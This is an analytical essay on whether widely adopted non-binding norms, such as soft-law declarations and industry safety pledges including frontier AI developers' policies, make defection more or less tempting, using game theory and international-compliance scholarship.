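# Do widely adopted non-binding norms reduce or increase the incentive to defect?

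## What counts as a non-binding norm, and what counts as defecting from it

A non-binding norm is a shared rule of conduct that creates no legal duty, such as a joint declaration by governments or a code of practice signed by the firms in an industry. Governments and companies often use such norms when a treaty or statute isn't feasible. There are reasonable arguments that a norm becomes harder to break once nearly everyone has accepted it, and also that breaking it may become more tempting.

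Suppose ten rival companies sell the same kind of product, and all promise in public to hold back each new version until it has passed a costly safety test. No court, regulator or trade body can make them do it. Nine keep the promise. The tenth may now find cheating harder than before, because customers and competitors expect the test and would notice if the company skipped it. It may also find cheating more profitable, because it can sell while the other nine wait for test results. Which effect is larger depends on details that the word "promise" doesn't specify, including who can check the test and what the tenth company would lose if the others caught it.

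### From expectation to treaty

Lawyers call written commitments soft law when they are not legally binding but are meant to guide behaviour. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) treat soft law as a continuum between fully binding treaties and purely political positions, with commitments gradually ceasing to count as soft law as they get weaker.

Expectations that the party concerned never signed are at the weak end of the range of norms. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the test-ban treaty was not in force. The United Nations Security Council still condemned the tests unanimously.

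Political declarations come next, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an explicitly non-binding text on security and cooperation in Europe. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, also include unilateral announcements in this category, such as President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. Industry codes and company pledges, including the White House accord of 2026 on AI, rank at roughly the same level. They differ from declarations mainly in who signs them, though some are far more detailed. Treaties rank highest.

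The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, has recently tried to define agreements that fall just short of treaties. The wording it provisionally adopted in 2026, which Santalova gives in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, covers written agreements among states and international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" matter because an agreement of this sort may still have legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states read an existing treaty, as Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, speaking as chair of the drafting committee.

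The line between binding and non-binding instruments is not always clear. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision in each. The Commission's definition also excludes private entities, so it doesn't cover pledges among companies. That exclusion would remove many of the cases relevant to who is tempted to defect, so a wider sense of "norm" that includes these pledges is more useful here.

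### Legal force, verification, penalties and breadth

Whether a rule is binding, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether violators face consequences are separate questions, though people often say "non-binding" when they mean that a rule is unmonitored or unenforced. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that agreements vary in their legal form, their arrangements for monitoring and sanctions, and their depth, which is how far they make parties depart from what they would have done without the agreement.

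Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, instead divide legalization into obligation, precision and the delegation of authority to third parties, but they too argue that each can vary without the others. They deliberately leave compliance out of their definition. If a rule counted as law only when states obeyed it, nobody could ask whether legal form makes states obey.

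A norm has *legal force* if breaching it breaks the law. SALT II, the second American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, comes close to isolating this feature because the legal duty ended while the text and the parties stayed the same. President Carter signed the treaty in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not ratify it either. Reagan still said the United States would keep to the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer report that both governments followed them on that basis for several years.

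*Verification* means procedures that let others check whether a party keeps its commitment. A binding treaty may have none. For example, the Genocide Convention has no formal monitoring system, as Guzman and Meyer note.

*Penalties* are the consequences of a known breach. Even strong regimes can have mild penalties. Under World Trade Organization rules, an injured state may in some circumstances withdraw trade concessions from the offender, but only to make it stop the breach. The offender pays nothing for past harm, so it keeps whatever it earned before the ruling.

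*Breadth of adoption* is how many of the relevant parties have accepted the rule. A head count can mislead, since nine signatories out of ten mean little if the tenth is larger than the other nine combined. Broad adoption also doesn't show that a rule is strong, since parties will quickly sign one that requires almost nothing of them.

The distinction between these properties limits what we can learn from the best-known cases, which involve chemical and biological weapons and are governed by law. Wunderlich and colleagues list both the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans possessing biological ones, among legally binding measures. For decades, these agreements lacked verification or enforcement. They therefore show how states behave when nobody enforces a rule, but they cannot settle how states behave when there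 is no law at all, especially since lawyers now regard the ban on use as customary law that binds even states outside the treaties.

The treaty record can still be used as evidence about pledges, with a correction. Guzman and Meyer share the common view that soft law changes behaviour less than hard law does, all else equal. If so, a treaty that a state secretly broke is good evidence of the weakness of pledges, since a pledge is unlikely to have held better. A treaty that states kept is weaker evidence in favour of pledges, because its legal force may partly explain why they complied. But all else is seldom equal, and Guzman and Meyer also agree with Raustiala that governments can often get more demanding terms by leaving them non-binding. The pledge may then change behaviour more than the watered-down treaty would have.

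### Ways of breaking a rule, and what does not count

Defection means acting against an accepted rule, openly or in secret. The word covers at least three kinds of conduct that work quite differently.

A party free-rides when it benefits from other parties' restraint without restraining itself. Guzman and Meyer imagine a small country that violates a large environmental agreement. The other members are unlikely to stop complying in response, so the small country keeps most of the benefit and avoids the expense of complying, even if it violates the agreement openly.

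In covert non-compliance, a party claims to keep the rule while secretly breaking it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The party gains only as long as the breach stays secret, so verification matters far more here than in the environmental case.

Competitive neglect is cutting back on safety because rivals would gain from one's own caution, as when a company shortens a six-week test to two weeks because a competitor launches next month. The written policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, reflect this pressure. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really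 changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Such a clause makes one company's caution depend partly on another's, though it is not itself competitive neglect.

A single act can fall under two of these headings. A company that cuts its test short to catch up with a rival, then tells customers it ran the full six weeks, commits both neglect and covert non-compliance.

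A party that openly withdraws from a rule has stopped cooperating, but unlike a covert defector, it does not deceive anyone who relies on it after the announcement. Anthropic's scaling policy, its own safety rules for increasingly capable models, is a borderline case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The version of 24 February 2026 took a different approach. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers and one company cannot keep it low alone. Anthropic published the revision, so the change was not covert. But its reasoning resembles that behind competitive neglect, and a competitor weighing its own pledge may react to an announced exit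 much as it would to a breach.

Honest disagreement is harder to tell from cheating. If ten companies promise to test their products "adequately", one may stop after a week and believe in good faith that it has complied. Wunderlich and colleagues expect disputes about what counts as a violation even under loose, informal norms, and think they are hard to resolve without a procedure for consultation or settlement. Precision, in Abbott and colleagues' sense, helps because the vaguer a rule is, the more easily a cheat can pass for someone who reads it differently.

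One useful test is what the rule-breaker hopes others will do next. Guzman and Meyer distinguish a state that breaks a rule hoping its partners will keep obeying it from one that hopes they will change their behaviour too. The first is exploiting the rule, while the second is trying, perhaps clumsily, to amend it and gains nothing from being the only one to break it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

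Whether the tenth company profits from cheating depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, and game theory shows such rankings in small tables. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep or break a rule without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does.

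| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the rule either way. B faces the same choice, so both break the rule and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

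In the assurance game, or stag hunt, hunters who stay together can bring down a stag, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who stays gets that share only if the others stay too.

| Assurance game | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

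Now A does best by keeping the rule if B keeps it, and by breaking it if B breaks it, so A's choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to keep it. If A puts that probability at *p*, keeping the rule is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. With these payoffs, A should keep the rule whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation puts breaking ahead by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so A should break the rule however much A trusts B to keep it.

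A promise that nobody can enforce doesn't change the numbers in either table, unless breaking the promise itself harms whoever breaks it. In the assurance game, it can still change what the players do by raising *p*, though it is less clear how much it should raise it. Even if B intends to break the rule, B does better when A keeps it (3 rather than 2), so B has a reason to promise restraint whatever B plans to do. A would therefore be wise to look for evidence beyond the promise.

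The tables also help explain competitive neglect. In both games, a party that keeps the rule alone gets 1, the worst result, so fear that a rival will defect is reason enough to defect. Companies that would all prefer careful testing can therefore still end up cutting it. A party has a further reason to defect only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it gains by exploiting a rival it knows is keeping the rule.

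The parties may not know which game they are in. Guzman and Meyer observe that states cannot always see their partners' payoffs, and may want a formal treaty in case what looks like an easy coordination problem turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma. Both tables also describe a single encounter between two parties, and the incentives change when dealings are repeated or groups are larger.

### The incentive to defect and the number of defectors

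The gain from defecting is what a party gets by breaking the rule minus what it gets by keeping it, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this gain is always 1. In the assurance game, it is −1 when the other party keeps the rule and +1 when the other breaks it.

Counting defectors does not measure how a norm changes the incentive to defect, because nearly everyone will keep a rule that takes no effort to follow. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. The Soviet economy collapsed after 1990, so Russia had already made huge reductions before the treaty required anything of it. Russia's compliance therefore did not show that the treaty had overcome a temptation to pollute.

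Compliance can also be high when a norm increases the incentive to defect. Suppose a hundred states renounce a weapon, but two of them can build it without being noticed and do so. Compliance is 98 per cent, yet the weapon may be more useful to those two than it was before the ban, because none of their neighbours now has one to retaliate with.

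## How the gain from defecting changes as more parties comply

In the last example, a secret weapon became more useful as other states gave theirs up. Wide adoption can also make defecting less attractive, as when the only company to skip a safety test stands out. Whether the incentive to defect grows or shrinks depends on how the payoffs from keeping and breaking the norm change as more parties comply.

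*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Schelling (1973), gives a general way of comparing the two. It begins with ice-hockey players who still went without helmets after one of them had suffered a terrible head injury. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but that he wore no helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Each player chooses whether to wear a helmet, and his payoff depends on how many others wear one. Vaccination and whaling quotas have the same structure.

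### Payoff curves

Schelling plotted two curves against the number of other parties that keep a rule. One shows what a party gets by keeping the rule and the other what it gets by breaking it, so the vertical distance between them is the gain from defecting. In many cases both curves rise, because everyone, including those who break the rule, does better when more of the others keep it. Whether the gain from defecting grows or shrinks as more parties comply then depends on which curve rises faster.

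Schelling used the graph to extend the prisoner's dilemma from two parties to many. In the many-party version, the curve for defecting is always higher, so each party does better by defecting however many others comply. Everyone would still be better off if all complied than if all defected. There is also a smallest number of parties that would do better by complying together, even if nobody else did, than if everyone defected. Schelling called this number the minimum size of a viable coalition. Free riders outside the coalition do better still.

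The gap between the curves can widen, as in his whaling example. If a fixed number of ships hunt the same whales and most accept a quota, a captain who ignores the quota catches more with each additional ship that accepts it. The gap can also narrow. If shipowners split the cost of a lighthouse, an owner who joins one other pays half and an owner who joins nine others pays a tenth, so staying out saves less as membership grows. When the curves are parallel, the gap is constant, as in the two-party prisoner's dilemma above.

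Wider compliance increases the gain from defecting, as with the whaling quota, when compliant parties give up something a defector can take, such as customers or a military advantage. It reduces the gain, as with the lighthouse, when each new member makes membership cheaper, for example by sharing the cost of developing a safety test. Some norms have both effects.

The curves may also cross, and then the better choice depends on how many others comply. Schelling's example is carrying a visible weapon. A person may want to be armed if everyone else is, but not if nobody else is. Schelling asked in a footnote whether the same might hold for nations with nuclear weapons. There are then two stable outcomes, one with everyone armed and one with everyone unarmed, and people prefer the unarmed one. This is the assurance game with many players. Nobody wants to disarm alone, but once enough people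 have disarmed to pass the crossing point, the rest want to disarm too, and nobody has to police them afterwards.

This arrangement can fail if people hide their weapons, because nobody can then tell how many others are armed, and so which side of the crossing point they are on. Schelling thought it more likely that visibility would change the payoffs themselves, since the risks of carrying a weapon depend on whether others can see it. He thought the result might be a prisoner's dilemma. He suggested that reliable weapons checks could therefore help even where nobody could prohibit the weapons.

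With vaccination, the curves can cross in the other direction, so that the gain from defecting rises from below zero to above it as more people comply. When few people have had the vaccine, the risk of infection makes it worth having. Once most people have had it, the disease is rare, and the small risk from the vaccine may be larger than the risk of infection. Schelling imagined a health service announcing that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated, and mentioning that it would then be better to be in the remaining third. In such a case, the norm stalls at partial adoption rather than collapsing.

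A growing coalition can also discourage the last holdouts from joining. In the many-party prisoner's dilemma, outsiders do better with each party that joins, and they may eventually do better than they would if everyone complied. They then have no reason to join, even as a group. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be "too large" in this sense. The last few states or companies outside a nearly universal norm may therefore be the hardest to recruit, even if they don't doubt its value.

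All of these results assume that the parties are identical, that only the number of compliers matters, and that people can see what others are choosing and adjust to it. He stated these simplifying assumptions openly, and described the visibility of choices as a special case and "often an especially easy one to deal with".

### An illustration with ten companies

A simple formula can produce several of these shapes. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Take the ten companies that promised to test each product before selling it, and let *k* be the number of the other nine that keep the promise. Suppose that one company's gain from breaking it is:

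gain from defecting = *a* + (*r* − *p*·*s*)·*k*

Here *a* is the cost the company saves by skipping the test, and *r* is the advantage it gains from each rival that complies, such as sales it makes while that rival waits for results. The company is caught with probability *p*, and each complier can then impose a penalty *s*, for instance by ending a joint project. Each extra complier adds *r* to the gain from defecting and subtracts the expected penalty, *p*·*s*.

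With *a* = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the gain from defecting is as follows.

| Other companies that comply (*k*) | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.625 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 9 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

If cheating is always detected (*p* = 1), the gain from it falls from 2 when no others comply to −0.7 when nine do, and keeping the promise is the better choice once seven others keep it. If cheating is detected only half the time (*p* = 0.5), the gain rises from 2 to 2.9 over the same range. The direction changes at *p* = *r*/*s* = 0.625. Each company that accepts the norm makes cheating more tempting for the others if *p* is below this value and less tempting if *p* is above it.

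Among ten companies with *p* = 0.8, a company gains less by defecting as more of the others comply, but it still gains something when all nine do. *p* has to exceed about 0.9 before no company gains by defecting from universal compliance. Between 0.625 and 0.9, wider adoption reduces the gain from defecting but doesn't eliminate it.

Whether a promise holds also depends on the size of the group. At *p* = 0.8, the gain from defecting would fall to −0.1 with fifteen other compliers, so a promise that fails among ten companies could hold among sixteen. Schelling likewise called the many-party prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", meaning an assurance game with too few players to reach the point where his curves cross. He added that extra players don't always make a norm hold, because curves that run parallel or move apart never cross.

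The three kinds of defection correspond to different values in the formula. A country that free-rides on a clean-air agreement breathes the same air as the countries that comply, so their restraint gives it no special advantage and *r* is close to zero. If nobody punishes it either, its gain stays at *a* however many others join. A covert violator relies on a low *p*, which in practice depends on inspection and intelligence. For biological weapons, *p* has often been low. In competitive neglect, *r* is large, and *a* may also include avoiding the harm of being overtaken, which race models cover in more detail.

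The formula assumes that every complier punishes every cheat it catches. If all nine compliers punish a company that is sure to be caught, the company loses 0.7 by cheating, but if one of the nine doesn't, it gains 0.1. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that the incentive to punish falls as membership grows, at least for shared goods such as clean air. In that case *s* shrinks as *k* rises, and a norm can gain many adherents without becoming much better at deterring cheating.

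The parties also seldom have the same size or the same costs. A large company that waits for its test results may leave its rivals far more business than a small one does, and some companies would save much more than others by skipping the test. Schelling drew one case in which costs varied this way. Up to nine-tenths of the population could form a coalition that benefited its members, but the tenth with the highest costs had nothing to gain by joining.

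The effects also don't have to grow in proportion to the number of parties that comply. Nine waiting rivals may not leave nine times as many customers as one, since a single company can only serve so many. The gain from staying away can even change sign twice, as in Schelling's example of a committee meeting. Attending isn't worthwhile if too few others will come to make a quorum, becomes worthwhile when one more person would complete it, and stops being worthwhile when enough others will come anyway.

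### When the same parties meet again

The formula also describes a single decision. Most states and companies deal with one another for years, so a party that cheats may later lose the cooperation of others. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's.

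Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma in the table above round after round, and each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then breaks it for good (a strategy called the grim trigger). A party that keeps the rule gets 3 in every round, while one that breaks it gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that. By cheating, a party therefore gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. Let *d* be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal weight). The later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the immediate gain when *d* is at least one half, so a party that gives the future this much weight will keep the rule without any court or inspector.

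Repetition makes mutual compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each party expects the other to break the rule in every round, neither gains by keeping it, however patient they are. A repeated prisoner's dilemma thus resembles an assurance game, in which expectations matter a great deal and a public promise may help to set them.

Fearon worked out a more general condition for two states that use the grim trigger. An agreement is easier to sustain when the parties are patient, detect and answer violations quickly, gain little in the short run from cheating, and lose a lot if cooperation breaks down. In the example above, if cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheater collects 4 twice before the other party responds, and *d* has to be at least 0.71 instead of 0.5.

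The condition also implies that the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent when one defection could be decisive. If the prize for cheating once is 12 instead of 4, *d* has to be at least 0.9. If the prize is 102, *d* has to be at least 0.99, and few governments or boards of directors are likely to be that patient. A successful defection may also take away the others' ability to retaliate, for example by destroying their forces or driving them out of the market. They then can't punish the cheat in later rounds, so the threat of retaliation would not deter even a perfectly patient party. Wide adoption can add to this danger if, as in the secret-weapon example, the cheat's neighbours have disarmed.

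Retaliation is also harder to organise with many parties. Members of a pollution agreement can't stop a violator from benefiting from cleaner air, and if they respond by polluting, they harm one another as well. Downs notes that states may instead withhold the benefits of another agreement, such as a trade deal, or treat the violator as an unreliable partner in future negotiations. States may also mistakenly retaliate against a violation that never happened. The accused may then retaliate in turn, and the agreement can break down although nobody cheated. Waiting for stronger evidence before punishing anyone reduces this risk, but it also makes it easier to cheat without being punished.

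Fearon added a stage in which states first agree on terms, and found another drawback of a long future. The longer states expect the terms to last, the more each can gain by holding out for better ones, so agreement takes longer to reach. He also observed that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The agreements governments conclude are therefore not a random sample of those they might have concluded.

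### What a high rate of compliance shows

The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all states keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time. If he was right, and states do this with little enforcement, the temptations described above might be rarer than game theorists suppose.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defended a version of this optimism, though they thought nobody could prove or disprove Henkin's claim. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption was instead that states generally tend to comply, and they gave reasons why this is plausible. Weighing the advantages and disadvantages anew for each decision takes officials' time, so governments usually follow the established rule. Bureaucracies also run on rules,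 and an official who proposes an outright violation must do a lot of persuading. Finally, states enter treaties by consent, after negotiations designed to fit the terms to their interests.

If states tend to comply, most violations need an explanation other than calculated cheating. Chayes and Chayes, and others in the managerial school, blame vague wording, lack of capacity and unforeseen social or economic change. They recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and that scholars who concentrated on them overlooked the methods governments mostly rely on.

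*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the best-known attack on the managerial school. It accepts that compliance is high, but argues that this is often because treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. States choose which treaties to make, and will rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep violating. Downs and colleagues compare states to school orchestras that switch to easier music after losing most of their rehearsal time. A school board member who counts wrong notes may find as few as before and wrongly decide that rehearsals were useless.

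A compliance rate therefore means little without some measure of how hard it is to comply, and for treaties Downs and colleagues propose depth. They also assume that deeper agreements are more tempting to break, at least where the parties face something like a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the benefit of mutual compliance grows, but the profit from cheating for one period grows faster. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter it if the cut is more than about 37 per cent.

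The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the ten-company example behaves similarly. If a more demanding safety test doubles the cost saved by skipping it, so that *a* is 4, the gain from defecting when everyone else complies and detection is certain rises from −0.7 to 1.3, and companies that complied with the easier test would skip the harder one.

Downs and colleagues conclude that deeper cooperation will generally need stronger enforcement, and that good compliance with shallow agreements is no reason to think otherwise. They admit that "the argument fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much less important in regulation than game theorists believe. If the parties only need a common procedure, as with transfers between banks in different countries, nobody gains by departing from it, so enforcement hardly matters.

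If they are right, deep agreements without enforcement should be scarce, and in arms control they found few before the Soviet Union's decline. SALT II, which both superpowers observed for years without ratification, did require cuts in launchers and bombers, but it also allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Its observance is weaker evidence that unratified promises work than it first appears. They make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

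The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons went much deeper, and they too had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This is plausible, but it weakens their test. If they can reclassify a deep agreement as shallow whenever circumstances have changed, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their claim.

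Their other evidence is that some violations look deliberate, which should be rare if noncompliance were mostly accidental. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which is hard to blame on vague wording. The developed countries that exceeded international fishing limits could have afforded to monitor their fleets, but they saw little point in restraining their own fishermen when other countries' fishermen would ignore the rules.

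Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school regards this as a success for openness and good design. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rules raised both *p* and *s* in the formula at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

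The managerial school's best available reply is that a treaty's effect can be understated when its depth is measured against what a state would have done anyway on the day it signs. Chayes and Chayes had argued that governments partly discover their interests by negotiating, as ministries, legislators and outside groups press their views. If so, that baseline may already reflect years of talks, and a treaty can look shallow because negotiating it had already changed what states wanted to do. On this reading, the emissions cuts that preceded ratification of the Montreal Protocol could count in its favour.

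Downs later explained that case differently. American chemical companies had developed acceptable substitutes for the harmful substances, which gave them a reason to lobby for the treaty instead of against it. He thought that changes in technology and prices usually changed governments' preferences more than discussion did, though he accepted that discussion could matter. Both explanations could be true, since the expectation of a treaty may also have encouraged companies to look for substitutes.

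A second managerial argument is that openness deters cheating even without penalties, because a violator who expects to be found out expects to gain less. If a company loses its advantage over restrained rivals once they catch it, and there is no penalty, the gain becomes *a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*·*k*. If detection is certain, the second term is zero and wider adoption no longer raises the gain, but the company still gains *a*, the cost saved by skipping the test. Openness alone can stop a norm from becoming more tempting to break as it spreads, but something else, such as habit or a penalty, has to outweigh the saved cost. Habit may well be enough when that cost is small, so the managerial view is most convincing for the kind of agreement that its critics call shallow.

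### The correlation between depth and enforcement

Downs and two colleagues tested the idea that deep agreements need enforcement, using fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify with confidence, and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. They scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and for its depth, which they estimated from how much members' behaviour had changed since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74.

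This is a strong correlation, and chance is unlikely to explain it. It fits the claim that governments attach enforcement to demanding agreements. It doesn't establish that enforcement made the agreements work, since governments that cared most about a problem may have both changed their behaviour and accepted penalties. The depth measure makes the cause harder to identify because it is based on what members did after signing, so it mixes how much an agreement required with how well it succeeded. Most of the agreements had no enforcement provisions, so the result also depends heavily on a small number of them. Downs called the depth scores crude and his data a small first step. All fifty were environmental agreements between states, so they are at best indirect evidence about pledges among companies.

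The test also can't show what would have happened to the same deep agreements without penalties. That would require comparing many deep agreements that differed only in whether anyone enforced them, and Downs noted that these are hard to find because governments seldom leave deep agreements unenforced. Counting punishments doesn't help either, since they could be rare because the threat of punishment is irrelevant or because it works so well that nobody has to carry it out.

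The dispute matters for breadth because an agreement can often attract more members by requiring less of them. Downs and colleagues suspected that this was why large regimes tend to be shallow, but said they didn't know whether states had to choose between breadth and depth. Downs later examined twenty-one of the fifty environmental agreements. Fourteen had started with soft commitments and open membership, while the other seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others over time. The median agreement in the stricter group was 53 per cent deeper on his scale, and the difference remained significant after he controlled for size. Nearly a third of the open agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.

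Membership of the stricter agreements also grew, by 308 per cent on average. Seven cases are too few to support a general rule, and the founders may have picked problems that suited a small group. Downs thought the approach would work only where a few members could gain substantially from an agreement among themselves, which is close to Schelling's requirement for a viable coalition. For example, countries that suffer from landmines can benefit from a ban even if some military powers refuse to sign it, but developing countries would gain little from a ban on missile-defence research that only they joined.

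## Why a promise without legal force may still be kept

In the ten-company example, cheating became less attractive only because the other companies punished it, but parties often keep promises when nobody has threatened to punish them. Shared expectations may make one course of action the obvious choice, or a party may worry about its reputation. Many people cooperate when they see others cooperating, and some parties come to believe that following a rule is simply right. Each of these mechanisms could grow stronger as a norm spreads, and if so, wide adoption would reduce the gain from defecting.

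### Shared expectations

Several governments usually compete hard to host the Olympic Games. But once the International Olympic Committee has picked a city, the losers don't stage rival Games, although the Committee is a private body that states don't directly control. Guzman and Meyer use this example to explain focal points, which are outcomes that each party chooses because it expects the others to choose them.

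A non-binding agreement can create a focal point as well as a treaty can. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, twenty-seven member states use similar procedures to inspect ships for safety and pollution. Officials can often conclude such an agreement without the approvals a binding one would need. Each new member also makes the common procedure a more obvious choice.

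Guzman and Meyer say that relying on a shared expectation works when the parties are fairly sure they won't want to deviate later. If their interests change, the expectation gives no protection.

Large groups can also need more trust than small ones. Suppose ten parties face the assurance game described earlier, with the same payoffs, but keeping the rule is worthwhile only if all nine others keep it. A party should then keep the rule if it thinks the chance of full compliance by the others is above one half. If it thinks each will comply with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, that chance is only about 0.39. It has to be about 93 per cent sure of each party before keeping the rule is the better choice. Wide acceptance helps in such a case only if it also makes each party's acceptance more believable.

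### Reputation

A government with a record of honouring costly agreements can get more in return for its next promise than one with a record of breaking them. Guzman and Meyer compare reputation to collateral. States pledge more of it when they sign a treaty, their most solemn kind of promise, but they also risk some of it when they make a non-binding promise.

Wide compliance could increase what a party risks by breaking a rule. When nearly everyone keeps the rule, a breach sets the violator apart and more potential partners have a reason to notice, whereas one more breach of a widely broken rule reveals little about the party responsible.

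Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt the traditional view that breaking one agreement damages a state's reputation across all of them. If it did, they would expect better compliance than we see, and it would be hard to explain why the same state keeps some agreements much more reliably than others. They imagine hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but can't build a website. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you may also decide not to let him look after your house. But if he has done other jobs for you faithfully for years, you conclude only that he is bad at programming.

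They argue that states judge one another in the same way. When a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to expect it to break only those agreements that are affected by similar changes in costs and that it values no more than the one it broke. Suppose one agreement is worth 10 a year to a state and another is worth 2. If the cost of complying with each rises by 3, the state gains by breaking the second but not the first, so its partners in the first have little reason to worry.

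Their examples fit this pattern. The United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation cared about the record that affected them. NATO allies also worked together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while the United States and the European Union were in a trade dispute over bananas.

Downs and Jones conclude that when states can exclude one another from the benefits of an agreement, as in trade, reputation protects powerful states most, because their partners have the most to lose by breaking promises to them. They also expect reputation to support compliance more in trade and security agreements than in environmental or human rights ones. They still think reputation matters, especially for new states and governments, which haven't yet built separate records in different areas.

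The number of signatories to a widely accepted pledge may therefore matter less than how many of them have related dealings with the violator that the violator values no more than the pledge. If the violator never valued the pledge much, the other signatories learn little from the violation.

Evidence that seems to show the effect of reputation also needs careful interpretation. Downs and Jones distinguish reputational losses from what they call linkage penalties. For example, the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization to put pressure on it over human rights, not because it expected China to break trade rules. Such pressure can deter a breach, but only if someone decides to apply it.

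Even a good record can be misleading. In a model by the economist Joel Sobel, which Downs and Jones discuss, a player earns trust by keeping its promises while little is at stake, then exploits that trust when cheating becomes more valuable.

Reputation can also be used to explain too much. Brewster, a legal scholar who thinks others rely on it too heavily, notes that strong enough reputational concerns could make compliance with a wide range of agreements look worthwhile. Researchers therefore need a measure of reputational loss that is separate from the compliance they are trying to explain. Guzman and Meyer admit that scholars haven't settled whether a reputation belongs to a state or to the government of the day. If it belongs to the government, a new one can drop its predecessor's promises with less damage to its own reputation.

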